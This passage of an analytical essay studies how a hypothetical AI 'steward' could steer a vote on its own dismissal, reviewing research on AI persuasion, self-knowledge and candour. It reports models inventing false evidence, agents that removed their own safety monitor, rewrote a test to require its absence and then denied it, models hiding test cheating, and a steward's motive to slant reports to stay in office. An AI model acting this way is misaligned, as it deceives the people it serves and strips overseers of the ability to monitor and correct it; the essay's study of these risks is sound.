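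The fourth experiment compared newer models from four companies, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41 and 89 per cent of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Persuasion in everyday use

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot, which behaved normally for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their users' view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a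 natural opening. The rest of the participants kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a referendum, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a finer measure of attitudes showed a small effect.

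The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never saw it mentioned. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation. The rarity of these mentions does not fully explain the covert chatbot's weaker effect, because even participants who received its arguments changed their opinions much less than those who had the open conversation. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it.

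These results are reassuring about a company that secretly slants its chatbot, but less so about a steward. The steward would not have to wait for the subject to come up, because citizens would come to the ten-year report wanting to know about the steward's record. Another experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes about half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and 60 per cent of the shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but the result suggests that one-sided information shifts the attitudes of people who have come to learn about a subject.

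A written report would probably persuade less than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, chatting with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. If a steward answered citizens' questions about its report, those conversations might therefore change more votes than the report itself.

The effects of a conversation also fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the contest with experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. Fading would protect citizens who read the report a year before the vote, but most of the effect might remain on polling day if they read it in the final week.

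A small average shift in attitudes can change many votes. The open conversation about basic income moved the average answer by half a point on a five-point scale. This changed the result of the imagined referendum by 21 percentage points, because people who were almost evenly split between yes and no needed only a small shift in attitude to change their vote.

### Measuring manipulation separately from its success

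A change of opinion is not evidence of manipulation, since the person may have heard a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques ("propensity") separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour ("efficacy").

One study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one version, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told to pursue it with manipulative techniques. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

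The researchers measured propensity by having another AI model search the replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model had been instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had not. To measure efficacy, the researchers recorded whether participants hardened their opinions or changed sides. They also gave participants a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of their payment for a cause.

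On public policy, the model told to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often as the other version, but it was not significantly more effective. Both versions did better than the cards on most measures. Instructions to manipulate did help the model strengthen people's existing preferences about investments and change their minds about supplements. Results also varied by country, with India differing most from the other two.

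Some techniques may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model might have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

Measuring propensity and efficacy would not catch the steward in the invented case. If the steward opened its report with the 170 successes to calm readers, the propensity score would be zero, because the eight techniques do not include selection, emphasis or order. The efficacy score would show how many readers changed their minds, but not whether they did so for good reasons.

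### What a ban on emotional tricks would leave

If these experiments are a guide, a law that forbade a steward to frighten citizens, flatter them or make them feel guilty would do little to reduce its power to persuade. Present AI systems persuade best by supplying a large amount of relevant-looking information, which such a law would still allow.

This is partly good news, because it suggests that evidence moves people more than tricks do, and rational persuasion would be impossible if it didn't. But people also have to be able to weigh the evidence, and nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes or weigh claims that the other side left out. Suppose a citizen asks the steward whether she should vote to keep it, and it accurately and calmly describes 37 of its successes. She might still have voted the other way if it had also told her about the flood.

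Limiting length might do more than banning emotion, since a length limit took away the AI's lead over the debaters. The ten-year report is already limited to two pages, but those could still hold several dozen claims, and a superintelligence might choose them much better than any present system could.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

All of this evidence comes from systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Most of it also comes from paid participants who had one short conversation with an AI about an ordinary political issue and heard only one side. These studies probably overstate AI's persuasive power in some ways, because people outside a study pay less attention and also hear from opponents. They may understate it in others, because a superintelligence could talk to the same citizens for years and earn their trust. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted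 AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

Persuasion may have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories of communication on which human psychology sets hard limits to persuasion. Their results also show diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points, so a model trained with a hundred times as much as the leading ones would gain about 3.2 points if the trend held. The 2026 contest is also consistent with a ceiling, because the AI did no better than the coached debaters once it had to write at their speed. If its advantage comes from volume, people's reading speed must eventually limit it. Persuasion is limited even when citizens are perfectly rational, since the steward that designed its own fitness test could win at most 60 per cent of the time.

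None of these results shows the limit of AI persuasion. Human experts' performance is not the limit, because AI systems already beat them. The trend in computing power is a poor guide to improvements in method. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from a hundred times the computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed.

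The experiment that slowed the AI down tested only what present AI systems could do with about 12 claims per conversation. It could not show how persuasive the 12 best claims would be if a system with a far better understanding of the subject and the listener chose them. On the other hand, personal information about listeners has made present models only slightly more persuasive, which may mean that people differ less in what persuades them than advertisers assume.

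There is probably a limit to how far a single report or conversation can move opinion, because people know and care about so much else. The limit would help citizens most when a large majority of them already agreed. If no report could move more than 10 per cent of the vote, a steward with the support of 25 per cent of citizens would lose whatever it wrote, but one with 45 per cent could still win.

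## Why is reporting on oneself harder than reporting on anything else?

In most of the experiments on persuasion, AI systems argued about public policy or conspiracy theories, but in the ten-year report the steward writes about itself. If it were reporting on a neighbouring country's flood defences, it would have no stake in whether readers approved of them, foreign engineers could check its findings, and the report would not change how well the defences worked. The steward has none of these advantages when it reports on its own record.

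### A stake in the verdict

Even a well-meaning steward has a motive to slant its report if it believes that people would drown if a successor took over. But that belief may be wrong. If two stewards have governed equally badly and one overrates its own work, that one will expect more harm from its dismissal and so have a stronger motive to slant its report. Citizens may therefore get the most slanted report from the steward they most need to dismiss, even if it has no bad intentions.

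The same mistake can affect both how a steward governs and what it reports. A steward that gave too little weight to privacy would run intrusive programmes, then leave the intrusions out of a two-page report because they seemed minor. An outside author with different blind spots might notice them.

Present AI systems favour themselves in some ways. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), researchers asked models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Google's models, however, recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, so the models did not generally favour their maker's products. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models rated job candidates and software. In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave a higher rating to the option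 associated with the AI system it identified as, such as a candidate who praised that system. The preference depended on which system the researchers told the model it was.

Without such a label, the favouritism may disappear. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which five models chose between texts by people and by AI. All five preferred AI writing, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human readers. But it found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A steward reporting on itself would always have the label, because it would know the record was its own.

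### A record that only its author understands

Readers can allow for a biased author if somebody else can check the work. Auditors can check a company's accounts because they understand them as well as the people who prepared them. Inspectors could confirm that the gates stayed open and that 40 people died. But if the steward's flood plan rested on calculations that no human could follow, they might be unable to tell whether a competent steward would have foreseen the error. They would then have to ask the steward whether its own mistake was excusable.

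Developers already depend partly on what AI systems write about their own work. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors search this text for signs of misconduct. The technology news site The Stack quotes OpenAI as finding less incriminating information in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The reasoning was often shorter, and sometimes nearly empty, as the model became better at doing tasks without writing out the steps. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A steward might likewise govern better than any earlier system while leaving inspectors less evidence of this.

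### What would happen without the steward?

Voters have to compare the steward with whatever would replace it. Suppose the steward predicts that floods will kill 50 people over the next ten years if it stays and 300 if it goes. The citizens keep it, and 50 people drown. The first prediction was right, but nobody can ever check the second, because the steward was never replaced. If 60 people would have died under a successor, the steward saved 10 lives rather than 250.

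Dismissing the steward would test the other half, but only after the vote. If 60 people then drowned under the successor, the citizens would learn that 300 was far too high, but they still wouldn't know how many would have drowned under the steward. If a warning frightens citizens into keeping a steward, nobody can check it, because the test requires dismissal.

Rewarding the steward for accurate forecasts could make this worse, because its developers would be able to score only the forecast about the option the citizens chose. Suppose the steward can predict its own results closely but is unsure about a successor's. It will score better if the citizens keep it, so it can raise its expected score by giving a gloomy forecast about the successor. That forecast is also unlikely to be proved wrong, because it discourages the citizens from making the choice that would test it.

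Doctors make similar claims about what would happen to a patient without treatment, but they can compare many treated patients with many untreated ones. A country has only one steward at a time. The last human government is a poor comparison because the country has changed in the ten years since, partly through the steward's decisions. The steward decided whether to write flood manuals that people could follow and whether to train human engineers. If it did neither, its claim that dismissing it would be dangerous might be true, but it would have caused that danger itself.

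### Forecasts that change the vote

The steward's forecasts may also help cause what they predict. If engineers read that the flood defences will collapse after the steward is dismissed, some may leave the country, and the defences may then collapse because too few engineers remain. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality.

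Publishing an election forecast can change the result. Some voters may join the side that the forecast shows winning (a bandwagon effect), and others may help the side that is losing (an underdog effect). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts the debate over whether forecasts can be accurate when people react to them. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing on election predictions, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that an accurate forecast can exist even when people react to it.

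Suppose the steward publishes a forecast that a share *p* of voters will vote to keep it, and a share *f(p)* then do. The forecast is accurate if *f(p)* = *p*. As an invented example, let *f(p)* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Then 30% would vote for the steward even after reading a forecast of zero, and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the vote. A forecast of 50% would produce a vote of 55%. The only accurate forecast is 60%, the solution to *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

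The steward could find this number by repeatedly correcting its forecast. If it replaced 50% with 55%, the vote would move to 57.5%, and a forecast of 57.5% would move it to 58.75%. Each correction halves the remaining error. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar process in machine learning, in which a developer releases a model, people react to it, and the developer retrains it on the results. The paper calls a model performatively stable when its predictions fit the outcomes that result when people act on them, and proves that repeated retraining leads to such a model under certain conditions.

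An accurate forecast exists for many other rules too. The vote must be between 0% and 100%, so a graph of *f(p)* starts on or above the line where vote and forecast are equal, and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate.

But the rule does not account for how people would have voted without a forecast. Suppose 45% would have kept it. By publishing the only accurate forecast, 60%, the steward would turn a defeat into a victory. Stuart Armstrong gives an extreme example in *Predicting perverse donors*. A donor has written a cheque for £1 million and asks you to predict the final gift, which can be anything up to £2 million. Whatever you predict, the donor will give one pound less, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor gives one pound more instead, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The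 original £1 million makes no difference to either answer.

Armstrong accepts that few donors behave like this. He thinks real self-confirming predictions occur mostly where events could easily have gone either way, notably in politics. A close vote on a steward would be an example.

### When accuracy leaves a choice

Now suppose many citizens wait to see which way others are leaning, so the vote reacts most strongly to forecasts near 50%. A graph of the vote against the forecast is then roughly S-shaped.

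| Published forecast (invented figures) | Vote to keep the steward | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Yes |
| 45% | 42.5% | No |
| 50% | 50% | Yes, but a small error would grow |
| 55% | 57.5% | No |
| 60% | 60% | Yes |

The steward can truthfully forecast either a defeat with 40% of the vote or a victory with 60%, because whichever forecast it publishes will come true. A rule that it must publish only accurate forecasts allows both, so its choice decides the vote. *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), distinguishes between learning, where a forecaster becomes more accurate by finding out more about people, and steering, where it does so by moving them towards what it has predicted.

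Citizens could not detect the steering by comparing forecasts with results. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, even if a small change in a forecast can abruptly change how people react, as long as it may choose partly at random among several forecasts. Someone who saw only these forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster was very good at predicting and had no influence on the outcomes.

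However, a vote can have two accurate forecasts only if voters react to the forecast so strongly that, somewhere between the two, one extra point in it adds more than one point to the vote. Research on opinion polls gives little reason to expect such a strong reaction. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, a survey experiment, found that people became more likely to vote for a party when they learned that it was gaining, and found no underdog effect. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* notes that published studies disagree about how strong both effects are. Voters might react more to a steward with a long record of being right than to a pollster, but a steward would probably have only one accurate forecast of most votes.

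The problem is more serious for forecasts of outcomes that depend on what people expect of one another. A forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money, and a forecast that it is safe can keep them calm, so either forecast may come true. A forecast about whether engineers would stay after a dismissal might work the same way.

The steward could refuse to forecast the vote. It could also forecast how people would vote if they saw no forecast, as one reader suggested to Armstrong, but publishing that forecast would still affect the vote. And a report on whether to keep the steward can hardly avoid predicting what will happen if it stays or goes.

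### Do AI systems know themselves?

Even a steward that wanted to tell citizens everything about itself could tell them only what it knew. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well nine language models knew their own habits, running three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often each model behaved in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected. They then correlated these rates with predictions from several sources. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly with the measured rates, and 0 would mean the predictions were no guide to them.

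| Who made the prediction | What they saw | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, about the first | The same measurements | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
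| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models' predictions reflected some knowledge of how AI systems behave in general, but almost none specific to themselves. The predictions were also biased in the models' own favour, putting their rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. The leading models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, although the study could have missed a small improvement.

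Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed their behaviour, so each model was partly describing what it had been like before training. A steward that learned about its faults from its record might face the same problem as Simon's forecaster, because learning about those faults would change them.

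A system that knows little about its general habits might still be able to notice what is going on inside it at a given moment. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

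In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, and the model described it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model described the word as intentional. Its reports about its intentions apparently drew on its internal states, and Lindsey could make those reports wrong by changing the states.

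Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that language models monitor themselves. They tested four models other than Claude, because outsiders cannot alter Claude's internal activity. In some trials they injected a concept into a model's internal activity, and in others they only pushed the model towards the concept through the text it read. The models often mistook the second kind of trial for the first, which suggests that they detected something unusual but could not identify its source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives evidence for self-monitoring. Its experiments changed a model's internal activity but not the visible text, and the model's reports changed as a result. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed and adds that people, too, confidently give reasons for their choices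 that were not the real causes.

### Do they admit what they know?

A system may know what it did and still not tell anyone. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted the instructions. Some models broke the instructions to pass the test, then reported that all the tests passed. The report was true, but it hid the cheating. The model clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 episodes of cheating (27%).

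*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two more serious cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In one, a researcher told an AI agent not to post anything while searching Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this as a reason to suppress automatic safety alerts as well. It told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

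The other agent ran on GPT-6 Astra and had to copy part of one program into another. It was told never to disable the safety monitor. When it passed the job to a second agent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents then took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required its absence. The first agent reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

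According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation for it. The agent's false denial looks like a lie, which would be a failure of candour, but the agent may have lost track of what it and the second agent had done, which would be a failure of self-knowledge. The user got the same false answer either way. OpenAI plans to rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activity, which might show which failure it was.

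Some models may be candid only when they expect to be rewarded for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in its training. The researchers taught each version either that its grader rewarded honesty while the company's leaders wanted finished tasks, or the reverse. The earlier version behaved much the same in both cases. The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded, and it broke its promises only 9% of the time when it believed that was honesty. A steward that had learned to be honest because a grader rewarded it might be less honest about anything it knew the citizens could not check.

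Training can make models more willing to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully told the user whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a goal they told it to keep secret, such as booking only one airline's far more expensive flights. They scored how well questioning the model detected secret goals, with 1 meaning that it found every one with no false alarms. The score was 0.98 for the trained model and 0 for the original, which always denied having a secret goal. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

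This result is impressive for so little training, but the goal was written in the model's instructions, so confessing to it required little self-knowledge. The trained model confessed whether or not it had achieved the goal, and it remained as able as before to pursue the goal and avoid detection.

A confession can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained models to imitate others that had secret bad habits, then asked them to confess. How often they confessed varied greatly with the habit and the wording of the question. One model that had imitated a harmless teacher and had no secret habit still gave a detailed confession, shaped mostly by the question. If a steward confessed to a failing, citizens would need other evidence to know whether the failing was real.

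Punishing misconduct could make an AI less candid. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI agent that cannot solve some of its tasks. After its developers introduce a penalty for cheating, the agent works honestly on the solvable tasks but learns to cheat secretly on the others, unless it gets a large enough reward for reporting that a task is impossible. In the paper's example, the necessary reward is 0.87 with one monitor and 0.70 with three independent ones. If citizens dismissed every steward that admitted a fatal error, they would offer very little reward for honest reports.

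### What greater capability would cure

Greater capability would probably fix many failures of self-knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, an outside model predicted a model's behaviour from its record better than the model itself could. A steward could therefore learn about itself by studying its logs, without any special inner sense, and a superintelligence would be very good at this. The evidence is mixed on whether capability improves introspection itself. Lindsey's most capable models did best, but Blandfort and Pawar found no clear gain. The steward could also know its conduct in detail without knowing whether its values were right.

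Candour is different, because knowing a fact doesn't give anyone a reason to reveal it. Capability might help a little by giving a system less to hide. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied when reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches a model to bluff, and found that the more often a model could succeed honestly, the smaller the relative reward it needed to stay honest. But a steward that rarely failed would still have some failures to hide, such as the flood, and would be better at hiding them than any present system.

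When GPT-6 Astra falsely denied removing its monitor, it may have been confused about what it had done. Because a superintelligence would be more capable, confusion would be a much less believable explanation for the same denial.

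## By what test would the citizens' judgment count as their own?

A steward could know its own record perfectly, answer every question about it truthfully, and still publish whichever of ten fair drafts would win it the most votes. By most definitions, this would not be manipulation. Citizens who find that unsatisfying could examine their own verdict instead of the steward's conduct. They could ask whether they would have reached the same verdict with more information or with no report at all, and whether they would have dismissed a worse steward. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests of this kind. A superintelligence could pass each of them and still steer the vote, though some would leave it much less room to do so than others.

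### What people would conclude with all the facts

Tarsney compares people's beliefs and behaviour after reading a statement with what they would endorse on informed reflection. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a question or a choice if she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to do the same to their behaviour. To "endorse" a belief or action here means to consider it appropriate for one's actual, less informed self. For example, a fully informed citizen has no need to read more before voting, but she might advise her real self to do so.

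These conditions don't require the citizen to reason well, or even to draw the right conclusions. Tarsney keeps the standard low so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think. He also wants to avoid paternalism. If the standard were what people ought to believe, an AI might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to protect their justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

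Suppose a citizen thinks it 50% likely that the 40 flood deaths in the invented report were avoidable. Under semi-ideal conditions she would say 60%, so she starts 10 points away from her informed view. A report that lowers her estimate to 40% is deceptive because it leaves her 20 points away. One that raises it to 58% is not deceptive, since it leaves her only 2 points away. One that raises it to 75% is deceptive because it overshoots and leaves her 15 points away.

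Any report that leaves the citizen's estimate between 50% and 70% passes, so the steward has room to influence her. Suppose she will vote to dismiss the steward if her estimate reaches 55%. The steward could publish a report that raises her estimate to 53%, which brings her closer to her informed view but doesn't change her vote. The report also isn't manipulative under the simple comparison of choices that Tarsney suggests, because she would have voted to keep the steward anyway. The steward can therefore leave any mistake in place if the mistake helps it.

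The test also depends on what information counts as available. Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. That works for a misleading advertisement, since the advertiser doesn't control the internet, but the steward compiled most of the public record of its own government. Suppose an unpublished file describes a cheap flood plan that would have saved everyone, and any citizen who read it would say 95%. Because no human has the file, it isn't available and the benchmark stays at 60%, so a report that brought every reader to exactly 60% would get a perfect score.

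Counting everything the steward knows as available would solve this problem but create another. No citizen could read it all in a lifetime, so somebody would have to choose what to show her and in what order. Two fair selections might lead the same patient reader to different conclusions, leaving no single informed view to compare her judgment with. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers a more demanding benchmark, what a person would work out for herself with infinite time and in good circumstances. Nobody could observe that, and Byrnes has no idea how to train an AI to aim for it.

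Tarsney's definitions also ignore the speaker's intent. Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on effects include fairly simple and harmless behaviour, and miss what is distinctive about strategic deception. In Berger's definition, the deceiver treats a claim as false and acts as it does because it wants somebody to believe the claim. Citizens would want to know if a steward had tried to mislead them and failed, which Tarsney's test would not reveal. But Berger's definition requires the victim to end up with a false belief, or without a true one, so it might not cover a steward that won votes through emphasis alone.

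### What people would have wanted without the report

Max Harms proposed penalising an AI for any difference between people's values and the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. He offered this only as a stopgap, and Byrnes thinks Harms understated how bad it is, because even plain true information can change what a person wants.

A citizen might want to keep the steward until she reads about the six weeks of silence. If we apply the baseline to her wishes, it was wrong to include the six weeks in the report. The report would have scored better without them, and one that changed nobody's mind would get the best possible score.

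A defender could reply that the baseline should protect only her basic values. She has always cared about candour, and she merely learned from the report that the steward had shown too little of it. This reply works for the six weeks, but true information can change basic values too. After reading a sober account of how the 40 people died, someone might care more about safety and less about cost for the rest of her life. Most people wouldn't call that manipulation.

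It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a steward. If it means publishing no report this year, the comparison is with citizens who have still spent ten years reading the steward's bulletins and sending their children to its schools. If it means never having governed, nobody knows what those citizens would want. Resetting the baseline every year would avoid this speculation, but a steward could then move people's values one point a year, staying close to each baseline, and still move them ten points in a decade.

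The steward could also win votes by staying silent. Suppose 54% of citizens would keep it if it published nothing, and 47% would keep it after a full and fair report. By publishing nothing, it would match the baseline exactly and stay in office. It would also match the baseline if a foreign government were spreading lies in its favour and the steward didn't correct them.

### Would a worse record have produced a different verdict?

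Citizens might not mind being influenced so long as their verdict still depends on the right things. A reader suggested such a test in response to Stuart Armstrong's essay *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*. Suppose someone asks an AI to help her choose shoes. If she would have ended up with blue ones whatever she had preferred to begin with, the AI has probably manipulated her. An AI that wasn't manipulating her would increase her knowledge and let her choice depend on her preferences.

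A steward that answered citizens' questions one by one could fail this test without saying anything false. It could tell people who care most about health about its best hospitals, and people who care most about privacy about a surveillance programme it had closed. If it always found the fact that would win each person over, everyone would vote to keep it, whatever they valued.

But another reader pointed out that the shop might have only blue shoes in stock. Telling the customer so would be truthful, and it would also lead her to buy blue shoes whatever she preferred. Similarly, a steward that had governed well by every standard would deserve the votes of people with very different values. So citizens also need to ask what would have happened if the record had been different. If the steward had kept the surveillance programme, would people who care about privacy have voted against it? If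 it would have won them over anyway by telling them something else, their votes were not a judgment on its record.

This test is close to the purpose of the vote, which can check the steward only if the result depends on how the steward has governed. But a steward could pass the test and still gain an advantage by always publishing whichever fair draft would win it the most votes.

| Steward's record (invented figures) | Vote to keep it after the least favourable fair draft | Vote after the most favourable fair draft |
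|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 68% |
| Middling | 46% | 54% |
| Poor | 30% | 38% |

The citizens keep a good steward and dismiss a poor one whichever draft they read, so their verdict does depend on the steward's record. However, a steward that always publishes the most favourable draft stays in office whenever the least favourable one would have won it more than 42% of the vote. This choice of draft lowers the pass mark by eight points, even though the verdict still depends on the record. The citizens would need to know both that there is a pass mark and where it lies.

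The citizens would also struggle to find out how they would have voted on a record that never existed. A third participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay objected that someone who has been open to manipulation may also have lost the ability to imagine the alternatives that would reveal it. The reader who proposed the test replied that it was meant to help people think more clearly about manipulation, not to withstand unlimited attempts to get round it. That defence is reasonable for a rule of thumb, but a superintelligence could make a great many attempts to get round the test.

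### Would the influence survive a full description?

Armstrong's essay is about Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who saw a warning of five incoming nuclear missiles in 1983 and decided not to pass it on. Armstrong imagines that Petrov ate porridge that morning and would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs. An AI butler that knew this would still have to serve him something or let him go hungry. One reader suggested that the butler could tell Petrov how each breakfast would affect him, so that Petrov could try to resist any effect he didn't approve of.

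We can turn this suggestion into a test by asking whether an influence would keep its force if it were fully described to the people it affects. Good arguments usually would. If a steward explains that it mentioned the flood because the flood is a reason to doubt its competence, the flood is still just as good a reason. Flattery usually loses some of its force when it is described, and the large type and the flood photograph would too if a caption explained that the steward had chosen them to frighten undecided voters.

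But an influence can still work after people learn about it because they can't resist it. Two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them, and the calming opening might still work with a note attached. A better version of the test would require readers to approve of the influence once they understand it.

A steward could use that approval to its advantage. Readers might think better of it for admitting to a small trick, and if the admission won more votes than the trick lost, the steward would have a reason to publish the admission. A full description would then have to include its own effect on readers. The reader who proposed telling Petrov about his breakfast conceded that there was a limit to how much an AI could explain to listeners much less intelligent than itself. If a steward had thousands of small reasons for the order of its sentences,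 it would have to leave most of them out of any summary that citizens could follow, and it would choose which ones to omit.

### The rules that AI developers have written

Versions of these tests appear in AI companies' documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This is a form of the disclosure test, but it relies on the model's comfort, so a steward convinced that it was saving people from drowning might pass the test while manipulating them.

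OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule, "Don't have an agenda", that the assistant must never try to steer a user in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Under this rule, selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts can both count as steering. The document also defines lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. By that definition, a report that left out the six weeks would be a lie. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the rule about agendas.

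OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously, and cites the value of human autonomy. On this view, a steward that slanted its report for the citizens' good would be pursuing an agenda that nobody had given it. This is a reason to reject the claim, which a well-meaning steward might make, that it has no agenda of its own because it wants to stay in office only for the citizens' good.

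Under OpenAI's rules, refusing to discuss a controversial subject also counts as a kind of agenda, because it implicitly supports the status quo. A steward following these rules could not keep quiet about the case for dismissing it. The rules usually allow persuasion when a user requests it, as when someone writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change her mind. A citizen could therefore ask the steward for its best argument for keeping it, and then for its best argument for dismissing it.

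OpenAI wants the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Both criteria would cause trouble if a steward followed them when reporting on itself. After ten years of its reports, 80% of citizens might approve of the steward, and most of the evidence about it would come from the steward. Critics might then get a fifth of the space, partly because of what the steward had already written.

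The other feature is who is in charge. OpenAI wrote the rules for an assistant that serves businesses and their customers. The assistant may not covertly pursue a goal that shapes what it writes without disclosure and consent, but OpenAI or the business can give that consent, as well as the user. A business can tell the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and its users may not know. Some forms of deception would still break OpenAI's usage policies. But if a government could instruct a steward as a business instructs an assistant, it could order a one-sided report, and the steward could comply without having an agenda of its own. The rules would protect the citizens only if the steward treated their consent as the consent it needed.

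Armstrong concludes that an AI should know how its actions affect people's decisions but ignore that influence when it chooses what to do, which is much like OpenAI's rule. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it. A good explainer notices confusion and plans how to clear it up. Since beliefs affect desires, the explainer is to some extent trying to influence the listener's desires too.

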